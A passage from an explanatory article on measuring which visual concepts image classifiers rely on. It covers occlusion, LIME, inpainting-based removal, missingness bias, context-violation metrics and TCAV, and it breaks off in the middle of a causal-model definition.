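# Measuring what image classifiers rely on by removing concepts and organising the results in an ontology

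## What it means to ask what a classifier relies on

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tram", "bus" or "macaw". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network applies, so good accuracy on test pictures does not show what in the pictures determines its answers. A network that labels trams correctly may respond to the vehicle, to the rails under it, or to the kind of street in which people photograph trams. If it relies on the rails, it may fail when snow covers them. Some methods in explainable AI, the field that studies such questions, remove one visible thing from a picture at a time and record how the classifier's output changes.

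### From a picture to a class score

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic and produces one raw output per class. The softmax function then usually turns the raw outputs into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces 4 for "tram", 2 for "bus" and 1 for "lorry". The powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is 64.7, and the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These probabilities are called class scores, or confidences, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

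Since softmax scores add up to 1, a class's score can fall either because its own raw output drops or because a rival's rises. If an edit to the picture raises the raw output for "bus" from 2 to 4 and leaves the one for "tram" at 4, the "tram" score falls from 0.84 to 0.49.

Differences between probabilities are also compressed near 0 and 1, so many evaluations use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). When a probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the odds drop from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11, and the log-odds drop by 2.40, from ln 99 ≈ 4.60 to ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A fall from 0.55 to 0.46 is the same 0.09 in probability, but it reduces the odds by a factor of only about 1.4 and the log-odds by 0.36. Anyone can compute log-odds from a probability reported with enough decimals, but a score rounded to 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

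### Why outsiders often see only the scores

The developer of a network can inspect its weights (the learned numbers), its activations (the intermediate values an image produces) and its gradients (how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel or activation). Many explanation methods need at least one of these. A person with black-box access can only submit images and read the scores. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the norm for deployed systems and for third-party APIs, which let other people's software call a model.

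According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and architectures to keep a competitive advantage. Internal teams may have full access, while users and outside researchers typically work with inputs and outputs, although some developers publish their models in whole or in part. Paying for a model does not necessarily give full access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places a company that deploys a third party's model in an intermediate position, with logs and configuration but without the weights or training data. Deeper access usually depends on the developer's goodwill, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out for the largest AI systems.

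A commercial labelling service shows users only part of a classifier's output. AWS's *detect_labels*, the documentation for a function of Amazon's Rekognition service, describes a response with label names, confidences, parent categories and, for common objects, bounding boxes. Its sample picture of a coast yields "lighthouse" at 98.5%, "rock" at 79.2% and "sea" at 75.1%. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so they cannot be the output of a single softmax over competing labels. The service omits labels below 55% unless the user sets another threshold. A label that falls from 80% to 50% therefore disappears from the response by default, and the user cannot measure the drop. The response includes the model's version number, which a careful user would check, because comparing scores from different versions does not show the effect of an edit.

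The term "black-box" has no fixed definition. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log-probabilities as grey-box access, one level above black-box. Research on image classifiers usually treats confidence scores as part of the output that black-box access provides. Methods that measure a change in confidence need these scores, because with only a label they could detect a change only when the prediction flips.

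### Pixels and concepts, one picture and many

The older and more familiar kind of explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image that marks the pixels that mattered most for the prediction. It needs no vocabulary, so it can highlight something nobody has a word for, but the viewer still has to interpret it. A bright patch on a parrot's head may mean that the classifier relied on the beak, the eye, the colour red or the edge between feathers and sky. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that a single map is an incomplete explanation, because many other maps can often explain the same classification equally well.

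A statement about a concept, meaning a visual factor that people can name, has a different form, for instance "without the beak, the score for macaw falls by 0.3". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) justifies this vocabulary on the grounds that a model can process pixels, but people explain things to each other in meaningful units. Concepts make an explanation clearer, but it can only mention what is in its vocabulary. If the classifier responds to a camera artefact that nobody thought of naming, the explanation will miss the artefact or attribute its effect to something else.

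Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one concerns a whole class or the whole model. Some explanations fall between the two and concern a subgroup of pictures with something in common. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider global explanations more informative than local ones for judging a model's robustness and deciding whether to deploy it.

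Naming concepts makes it easier to move from local to global explanations, because heatmaps can highlight the same feature in different places in different pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that exploits a watermark. If the watermark appears in different corners, SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, would probably return a separate cluster for each position. Results filed under the name "watermark" can be averaged regardless of where the mark appears.

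### Why a companion need not be a cause

The following example is invented, numbers included. A city archive holds 1,000 street photographs, of which 500 show a tram. A classifier gives "tram" a score of 0.90 on each of those 500 and 0.05 on each of the rest. Trams run through busy junctions, so traffic lights appear in 400 of the tram pictures but in only 100 of the others. The average "tram" score is then

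- with traffic lights: (400 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.73
- without traffic lights: (100 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.22

Traffic lights do not raise the score, even though pictures with them average 0.51 higher than pictures without them. If the archivist edits the traffic lights out of the 500 pictures that contain them and submits the pictures again, every tram picture still scores 0.90, every other picture still scores 0.05, and the average stays at 0.73. Pictures with traffic lights score higher on average because more of them contain trams. This kind of misleading association is called confounding.

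A second classifier, trained on the same photographs, might really have learned to use traffic lights, and its averages could show much the same gap, so comparing averages cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Comparing each picture with an edited copy that differs in only one thing can distinguish them. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together, yet editing out the cars leaves the "bicycle" score virtually unchanged. Their formal definition of a causal effect builds on this idea.

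The test is less reliable when the edit changes anything besides the concept. If the archivist's software smears the front of the tram while erasing a traffic light, a fall in the score may come from the smear. For some concepts, a clean edit is hard even to imagine. Goyal and colleagues mention the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor", where the ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and pose.

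### Necessary and sufficient

A change in the score and a change in the prediction are separate results, as one photograph from the same invented archive illustrates. It shows a tram on rails, an overhead wire and a traffic light.

| Edit to the invented photograph | "Tram" score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | tram |
| Remove the traffic light | 0.90 | tram |
| Remove the overhead wire | 0.70 | tram |
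| Remove the rails | 0.30 | bus |
| Remove the vehicle | 0.04 | crossing |
| Keep only the vehicle | 0.35 | bus |
| Keep only the vehicle and the rails | 0.85 | tram |

A concept is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if keeping only that concept preserves the prediction. In this picture the vehicle and the rails are both necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own. A concept's contribution score is the score before its removal minus the score after it. The overhead wire has a contribution score of 0.20, but it is not necessary, because the prediction stays the same without it. The vehicle is the class object, the thing that the label names, while the rails are a context object. The archivist should worry that this classifier cannot recognise a tram without the rails.

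If the photograph had shown two trams, each on its own track, removing either tram would probably have left the prediction unchanged. Neither tram would then count as necessary, even though either one with its track might have been enough to produce the prediction.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, apply the same two ideas to sets of pixels and add that the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also qualify. Their results on ResNet50, a widely used network, are a reason for caution about sufficiency, because revealing more of an image can overturn a correct prediction. For a photograph of a ladybug, they found a small set of pixels that alone yields "ladybug". When they restored a few more pixels of the photograph, the prediction changed to a young newt, and with the whole photograph visible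 it was "ladybug" again.

Hiding part of an image can also raise a classifier's confidence. ResNet50 classifies Kelly and Chockler's picture of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence rises to about 0.76 when it is given only a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. Some of the hidden pixels were therefore lowering the score. A concept's contribution score can likewise be negative, which means that the classifier becomes more confident when the concept is removed.

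The definitions apply to concepts as well as pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the output when kept or change it when erased. It erases them from the network's internal representation, but someone with only black-box access cannot do that and has to change the image instead.

### Masks, inpainting and ontologies

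A mask is a grid of the same height and width as the picture, with a 1 at each pixel that belongs to the concept and a 0 everywhere else. Segmentation models, which outline objects, can draw masks automatically. Unlike rails and beaks, "night time", which Goyal and colleagues also count as a concept, has no outline, so masking it would mean masking the whole picture.

The masked region then has to be filled. A grey block is the simplest choice, but it is an unusual object in a street scene and may affect the score. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the region with plausible content, such as more road surface where the rails were. This keeps the picture looking like a photograph, but the classifier can still respond to the new content. If the generative model paints a bus where the tram was, the score for "bus" will rise for reasons that have little to do with the tram.

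An ontology stores knowledge as typed entities and the relations between them, with formal rules about which relations are allowed. A simple hierarchy, such as the one in which AWS lists "Vehicle" and "Transportation" as ancestors of "Car", covers one kind of relation, while an ontology can hold many. For the invented archive, it might contain an entity for each photograph, concept and removal, and link each removal to its photograph and concept. A user could then query it for the average drop after removing rails from all pictures classified as "tram". Software can also check the records against the rules and flag errors such as a removal that is linked to no photograph. Russo and colleagues point out that most structured data formats lack the formal semantics needed for such checks. The checks show whether the records are consistent with each other, but they don't show whether a mask was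 accurate or an edit clean.

### The five steps

Methods that measure concepts by removal combine these pieces in much the same order. Several cover only part of the sequence, but OCCAM, published in May 2026, covers all of it.

1. **Name the concepts.** A person, a fixed list or a language model proposes what is visible in the picture: vehicle, rails, overhead wire, traffic light.
2. **Locate them.** A segmentation model draws a mask for each name. A name without a usable mask drops out.
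3. **Remove them.** An inpainting model fills one mask at a time, so that each edited picture lacks one concept.
4. **Measure the change.** The classifier scores the original and every edited picture, and the difference is the contribution score. A picture with four concepts needs five queries and no view of the classifier's insides.
5. **Aggregate over images.** The contribution scores from many pictures go into a common store, where a user can ask how much "tram" depends on rails in general.

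## Hiding regions and removing objects, 2014 to 2019

Researchers removed parts of images before they had a way to name what they were removing. To test whether a classifier finds the labelled object or only uses its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014. The classifier was a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over every part of an image. They had trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

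### Covering regions and watching the score

One of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" drops, and if the ball is still visible, the prediction changes to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded from such drops that the network locates objects.

The drops are good evidence that the class object matters in these photographs, but they do not show that the network ignores context. To show that, the experimenter has to cover the tennis ball, which is context for the "pomeranian" score, and check that the score does not drop. For the "tennis ball" score in the same photograph, the ball is the class object and the dog is the context.

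In the second example, the network's strongest internal feature responded to lettering on a car, but the class score was most sensitive to a wheel. Someone who looked only at the activations would have concluded that the lettering mattered most to the classification.

Zeiler and Fergus also masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs, an early attempt at removing the same named part from several pictures. They then compared how the network's internal features changed. In the fifth layer, masking the same part changed the features more consistently from dog to dog than masking random parts did (a disagreement of 0.067 to 0.079, against 0.107). In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). This test requires the network's activations, unlike the sliding square, which needs only black-box access.

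Each value in the heatmap is the contribution score of the square of pixels at that position. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran the method on images of 224 × 224 pixels, moving a 29 × 29 square in steps of 3 pixels. That gives 66 × 66 positions, or 4,356 edited images per heatmap, whereas removing four named concepts takes four edited images. The heatmap also depends on the size of the square, since a small one may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it.

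Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced the square with superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Their method, LIME, greys out random sets of superpixels and queries the classifier on each edited image. It describes each of these images by a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every visible superpixel, and then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the row. The fit minimises

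Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the edited image z, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, and w holds one weight per superpixel. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks with the distance D between the edited image and the original, so images with little hidden count most. LIME allows only a limited number of non-zero weights, to keep the explanation short, and the superpixels with the largest weights form the explanation.

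Hiding several regions at once helps when the classifier needs only one of them. In the invented photograph with two trams, covering either tram alone doesn't change the classifier's output, so a sliding square too small to cover both would mark neither as important. Some of LIME's random samples hide both trams, so the linear model it fits gives each a positive weight. But a linear model has no term for "either one is enough", so the user can't tell from the weights that the classifier needs only one tram.

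Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original image. They also give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of superpixels to hide would reveal this, because the tone covers the whole image. The method was also slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network.

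Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published RISE in 2018. It multiplies the image by thousands of random, soft-edged masks and runs the classifier on each result. A pixel's importance is the classifier's average score across the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. Like LIME and the sliding square, RISE needs only black-box access, but unlike LIME it does not fit a linear model.

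### What to put in the hole

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the covered region. The usual choices were grey, black, random noise and a blurred copy of the region, all of which can produce images unlike any in the training data.

Agarwal and Nguyen show how strongly a classifier can react to grey filling. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a score of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car reduced the score to 0.391, but when LIME greyed out patches of the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. The drop was smaller when an inpainting model filled the same background patches with plausible scenery, which suggests that the grey filling had exaggerated the background's importance.

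They then ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 edits each, and counted the classifier's predictions for the edited images. About 20.5% of the 100,000 predictions fell into only three of the 1,000 classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). An even spread across the classes would put 0.3% in those three. The photographs showed dogs, nails and other things, but their greyed-out copies shared a puzzle-like pattern.

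Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this distortion missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels one after another and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each image hidden at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were already largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Predictions also flipped quickly when Jain and colleagues hid the least relevant squares first, which would be unexpected if lost evidence caused the flips.

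Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the most important regions agreed between colours barely more often than random choices would. They then hid the regions that LIME ranked highest. This changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than following a random ranking, because hiding any region disturbed the network so much that the choice of region hardly mattered.

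Other flat colours and random noise gave similar results to black. A blurred fill reduced the bias but left enough information that Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph by eye. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. It recommends inpainting or blurring, though the evidence on blur makes it the weaker of the two.

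Jain and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which need more than black-box access. The first is to retrain the network on images with half of their squares missing. This largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50, but findings about the retrained network may not hold for the original. The second is to use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a set of tokens. A transformer can run without the tokens of the hidden patches, so nothing has to be put in their place. With those tokens left out, the transformer mostly kept its prediction or changed it to something related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

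Another experiment removed a whole kind of object by covering the people in 21,634 photographs with black boxes. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotations for 80 kinds of object. After the people were hidden, ResNet-50 changed its answers about which other objects were present more than the transformer did. Some of this difference may arise because the two networks learned to rely on people as context to different degrees, but the experiment cannot separate this from a reaction to the black boxes.

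In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same bias in medical classifiers. One of their vision transformers correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant patches and leave the tumour visible. So transformers can also show the bias when patches are blacked out instead of removed.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on masked images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy and 80% of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. Part of such a shift may be justified, because a mask sometimes hides the tumour. But the skew towards "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches,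 where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

They reduce the bias without changing the network. They correct its raw outputs z with a linear formula, Wz + b, fitting W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the prediction for the intact one. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, this often worked at least as well as retraining. An outsider can use the method if they can see the raw outputs for all classes and collect enough pairs of intact and masked images. But even when the mask hides a tumour, the formula is still fitted to predict "tumour", so the correction may also shrink real effects. Filling the masked region with the mean colour, their simplest alternative, gave inconsistent results.

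### Sampling the fill from a generative model

The remaining option is a better filling. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from a definition of what it means for a classifier not to see a region. Its score should then be the average over everything that could plausibly be there, given the rest of the picture:

p(class | rest) = average of p(class | rest, fill) over plausible fills

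Nobody can compute this average exactly, so they draw the fills from a generative model. Their strongest model is the Contextual Attention GAN, an inpainting network that continues the surrounding texture into the hole. They compared it with a weaker generative model, a local average of the neighbouring pixels, and the three usual fills of mean colour, blur and noise. On 1,000 photographs with random pixels missing, where the object should remain recognisable, the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with fills from either generative model than with the usual fills.

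FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being dropped and adjusts these probabilities by following the classifier's gradients, rather than testing regions one by one. A generative model fills in the missing pixels. The final probabilities form the heatmap, which takes about a minute to compute per image. Because FIDO needs the classifier's gradients, it is not a black-box method.

Chang and colleagues tried two goals for the search. The first, a test of necessity, looks for the smallest region whose replacement sharply lowers the class score. The second, a test of sufficiency, looks for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is replaced. They used the second because the first produced more artefacts. They suggest this happens because a small odd change can easily lower the score of one class by raising any of the 999 others. These artefacts arise when an algorithm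 is free to search for the most damaging pixels. A mask that follows the outline of a named object removes that freedom, although the content used to fill it can still lower the score by accident.

The evaluation on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images gave mixed results. One measure, the saliency metric, crops each image to a box around the important pixels and gives a lower, better score when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the class. FIDO with the inpainting network scored −0.021, compared with 0.836 for FIDO with the mean colour and 0.392 for the boxes people had drawn around the objects.

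The other measure counts how often a box around the important pixels fails to match the human-drawn box. FIDO with inpainting failed on 57.0% of images, compared with 46.9% for a box placed in the centre of every image. Chang and colleagues reply that the important pixels need not fill the object or even lie on it. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO marked part of the net around it. If the classifier uses the net, a heatmap confined to the fish would be wrong, even if it looked tidier. The same objection applies to any evaluation that treats the class object's outline as the correct answer.

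### Putting an inpainter into older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether better filling alone would improve three existing methods: the sliding square, LIME, and Meaningful Perturbation, which uses gradients to search for the smallest region to blur. In each, they replaced the grey or blurred fill with the output of DeepFill-v1, the inpainting network that Chang and colleagues had used. Before changing the fill in Meaningful Perturbation, they built a simpler version, MP2, with four fewer settings to choose.

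Before that, they tested four ways of filling the gap left by a removed object. They used an automatic segmentation model to cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gap in each of the four ways, and ran a classifier to identify the species. The classifier had identified the species correctly in 92.3% of the intact photographs.

| Fill in place of the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
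|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The classifier thus recognises a blurred bird three times as often as an inpainted one, and a grey silhouette one and a half times as often. Noise lowers recognition even further than inpainting, but it creates the unnatural images that inpainting was meant to avoid. In the 8.9% of cases where the classifier still succeeds after inpainting, it must have used the habitat, traces at the edge of the mask or something that the inpainter copied from the bird. Which of these it used cannot be determined from the percentage.

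The main comparison used 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The localisation error is again the share of images where a box derived from the heatmap misses the object. The deletion score tracks the class probability as a program sets the most important pixels to zero step by step. A low score means the probability falls sharply early on.

| Method (ImageNet) | Localisation error: usual fill | Localisation error: inpainting | Deletion score: usual fill | Deletion score: inpainting |
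|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

Inpainting helped in every row, and the deletion scores also improved on Places365, a collection of scenes. Some of the gains are tiny, such as MP2's improvement in localisation, which amounts to about seven photographs out of 2,000. A box around the entire image would achieve an error of about 39%, close to the sliding square's. The deletion score also has a problem, because the deleted pixels are filled with a flat value, which brings back the distortion that inpainting was supposed to remove.

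Direct measurements of the score changes are more convincing. When Agarwal and Nguyen moved a large square around outside the object's box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average with a grey fill and by 0.04 with inpainting, so more than half of the apparent influence of the surroundings came from the grey. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a white sheepdog, grey patches pushed the score close to zero almost wherever they lay, while the inpainted versions kept a high score unless the dog's eye was missing. LIME's heatmaps also changed less from one random seed to another once it used the inpainter, although ordinary LIME was often more stable on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

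Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about the goal of the search. They prefer to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the score, because this leaves most of the scene in place and an inpainter fills gaps from their surroundings. If the task is to keep the object and replace everything else, the inpainter has to generate the background from the object alone, and they found that it pasted feathers and beaks into the background of bird images. MP2 with inpainting also beat FIDO on their measures, with a localisation error of 24.03% against 27.9%. These measures depend heavily on how they are set up, and FIDO's own paper reports an error of 57.0%. Chang and colleagues fixed the threshold for drawing boxes at 0.5 and used all the images, while Agarwal and Nguyen tuned the threshold and used only correctly classified images.

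The dispute matters in practice for anyone who tests concepts. An inpainter can remove the rails from a street scene reasonably well. Testing whether the rails alone suffice requires it to repaint the street, so the result is less reliable.

### Removing whole objects

All these methods produce maps of pixels. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) instead removed entire objects that already had names. It used the human-drawn outlines in COCO, enlarged each one slightly to catch the edges, and filled the gap with an inpainting network trained for object removal. The network had no access to the classifier, so it could not have learned to fool the classifier.

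Their multi-label classifier scores each of the 80 COCO categories separately for each photograph, so a higher score for "monitor" does not in itself lower the score for "keyboard", as it could with softmax.

Certain objects in COCO often appear together. Over 90% of the photographs with a skateboard, a surfboard or a tennis racket also show a person. The reverse does not hold, because people appear in all sorts of scenes. Computer mice, keyboards and monitors, however, each tend to appear with the others, so a classifier can do well on such photographs by detecting the monitor and guessing that a mouse is present.

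To detect this, Shetty and colleagues compare two kinds of edit to the same photograph. They remove the class object c and leave its context, and they remove one context object at a time and leave c. Let S(c, image) be the classifier's score for c. A classifier that is robust to context should satisfy

S(c, image without one context object) ≥ S(c, image without c)

for every context object in the photograph. In words, a picture with a keyboard and no monitor should get a higher "keyboard" score than a picture with a monitor and no keyboard. The inequality leaves room for a sensible use of context, since the score may fall when the monitor goes, as long as it stays above the score without the keyboard.

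One of their photographs clearly violates it. The "keyboard" score is 4.67 after removing the keyboard and 1.99 after removing the monitors. These are raw outputs, which the usual formula for a single label, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.88.

Two rates summarise such violations over all photographs that contain c. V-min is the share of photographs in which the lowest score after removing a context object is below the score after removing c. V-mean uses the average of the context-removal scores instead of the lowest. Suppose the "keyboard" score for a photograph of a desk is 4 without the keyboard, 2 without the monitor, 5 without the mouse and 6 without the cup. The photograph counts towards V-min because the lowest context-removal score, 2, is below 4, but not towards V-mean because the average, 4.3, is above 4. V-min is the stricter rate, and a photograph with many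 context objects has more chances to count towards it.

Averaged over the categories, the baseline classifier had a V-min of 34% and a V-mean of 24%. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these violations. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with an object above those without it, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.88 on "mouse" but violated the inequality in more than 90% of that category's photographs. "Keyboard", "sink" and "tennis racket" also combined an average precision above 0.8 with a V-min above 50%. Zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look like nothing else in the collection, did well on both measures.

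A poor edit can also produce a violation. If the inpainter leaves behind the mouse's shadow or cable, the classifier can still use it as evidence of a mouse, and the score without the class object will be too high. The violation rates therefore depend on both the classifier and the quality of the removal.

### Training against the violations

Shetty and colleagues then trained on the edited photographs, which is one way to repair a biased model. In one version, they removed a random object from a photograph, deleted its label and trained on the result alongside the originals. In another, they added the inequality to the training objective, with a penalty equal to the amount by which S(c, image without c) exceeds the lowest score among the context removals. For an independent test, they used the 1,071 usable images from UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations.

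| Training | Average precision on COCO | V-min | V-mean | Average precision on UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.60 | 34% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Plus random removals | 0.61 | 32% | 22% | 0.54 |
| Plus ordering constraint | 0.60 | 25% | 14% | 0.52 |

The ordering constraint reduced the violations most, and for "mouse" V-min fell from 95% to 36%. Part of this reduction is expected, because the training penalised exactly what V-min counts, on images from the same inpainter. UnRel contains no edited images, so its column is better evidence that the classifier depends less on familiar surroundings. The gains on UnRel are modest, and random removal did best. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on photographs with at least two objects, the ordering constraint did best on UnRel, scoring 0.51, compared with 0.49 for random removal and 0.46 for the baseline.

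### Which object disturbs which

They also examined a segmentation model, which assigns a category to every pixel, on the street scenes, rooms and landscapes of a second collection, ADE20k. Its quality for one category is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either of them covers. For each pair of categories they computed

AR(a, b) = share of photographs with both a and b in which removing b changes the IoU of a by at least a threshold α

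The result is a matrix with a row for each affected category and a column for each removed one. The matrix is an early form of global explanation built from removals, because each cell summarises many photographs and its row and column are both named categories.

Most cells in the matrix were close to zero and a few were high. Removing the plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of photographs, which Shetty and colleagues consider harmless because an empty pot looks like a bin. Removing cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21% and of the sidewalk in 22%. The model apparently used cars to tell the road from the sidewalk, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car on an empty street. The matrix counts changes in either direction, and some removals improved the results. For example, the model segmented the other chairs and sofas better when an armchair was removed from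 the room.

Training with removals reduced the largest effect of any removed object from 21% to 9% for the road and from 22% to 14% for the sidewalk. Choosing the objects to remove at random lowered the average IoU over all categories from 0.377 to 0.320, because many objects in ADE20k, such as beds and mountains, are too large to paint over convincingly. The best strategy favoured categories that the model already segmented well and raised the average slightly, to 0.385.

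Shetty and colleagues give two reasons to think that the effects come from the missing object, not the inpainting. First, the matrix is mostly empty, whereas artefacts should disturb the segmentation whichever object is removed. This rules out a general sensitivity to inpainting, but not artefacts specific to certain pairs. For example, cars stand on roads, so removing a car always puts inpainted pixels next to the road. Second, they mirrored the object's mask from left to right and inpainted that area instead, leaving the object in place. The segmentation hardly changed. The control is well designed, but they report it only for example pictures, without a rate over the collection. OCCAM has its own check for inpainting artefacts.

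Results on unedited photographs also suggest that the model relies on cars. Its segmentation score for the sidewalk was 0.67 on 258 real scenes with cars and 0.40 on 149 scenes without them. For the road, the scores were 0.86 and 0.68. These gaps are weaker evidence than a removal, which compares the same photograph before and after the edit, because streets without cars may also have narrower sidewalks, odder surfaces or worse light. Comparing two models on the same 149 scenes avoids this problem. The model trained with removals scored 0.46 for the sidewalk on those scenes, compared with 0.40 for the model trained without them.

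The method requires people to have outlined every object, so it cannot run on a new photograph without annotations. The vocabulary is fixed at 80 categories in COCO and, for removals, 90 in ADE20k, and it leaves out lighting and the type of scene. The inpainter also fails on large gaps, so Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that cover less than 30% of the image. A tram that fills the photograph would therefore stay, although measuring how much the classifier relies on the rails requires scoring the image without the tram.

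## From correlated concepts to causal effects, 2018 to 2025

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, so TCAV needs no outlines, unlike the method of Shetty and colleagues, and can also test stripes or colours. Its scores can mix concepts a classifier uses with concepts that only occur alongside them, and much of the later research tries to separate the two.

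### TCAV: a concept as a direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 pictures from a search engine. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.

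The next step measures how the raw output for "zebra" responds when the activations move slightly along this vector. For a photograph x of a zebra, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇r(a) · v

where a stands for the photograph's activations in the chosen layer and r for the function that computes the raw "zebra" output from them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If it is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9, whether the increases are large or tiny.

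Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". The method needs activations and gradients, so it does not work with black-box access.

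A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of chief executives and sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar photographs showed pinstripes, possibly because executives wear suits and ties. A TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore reflect a network's response to pinstripes.

### Concepts cause the image, and the image causes the output

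Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Goyal and colleagues that described TCAV's main weakness. In the paper's example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, so a method that relies on correlations may wrongly present "car" as a reason for "bicycle" predictions.

Goyal and colleagues consider global explanations much more vulnerable to confounding than local ones, because the pixels of a single picture fully determine the classifier's output. They add that confounding might return when a trained model determines how the pixels are changed. This could happen with inpainting, since an inpainter trained on many pictures of trams on rails may paint traces of one next to the other.

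To define the effect of a concept, Goyal and colleagues describe how pictures come about with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify what produces each variable:

(C₀, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

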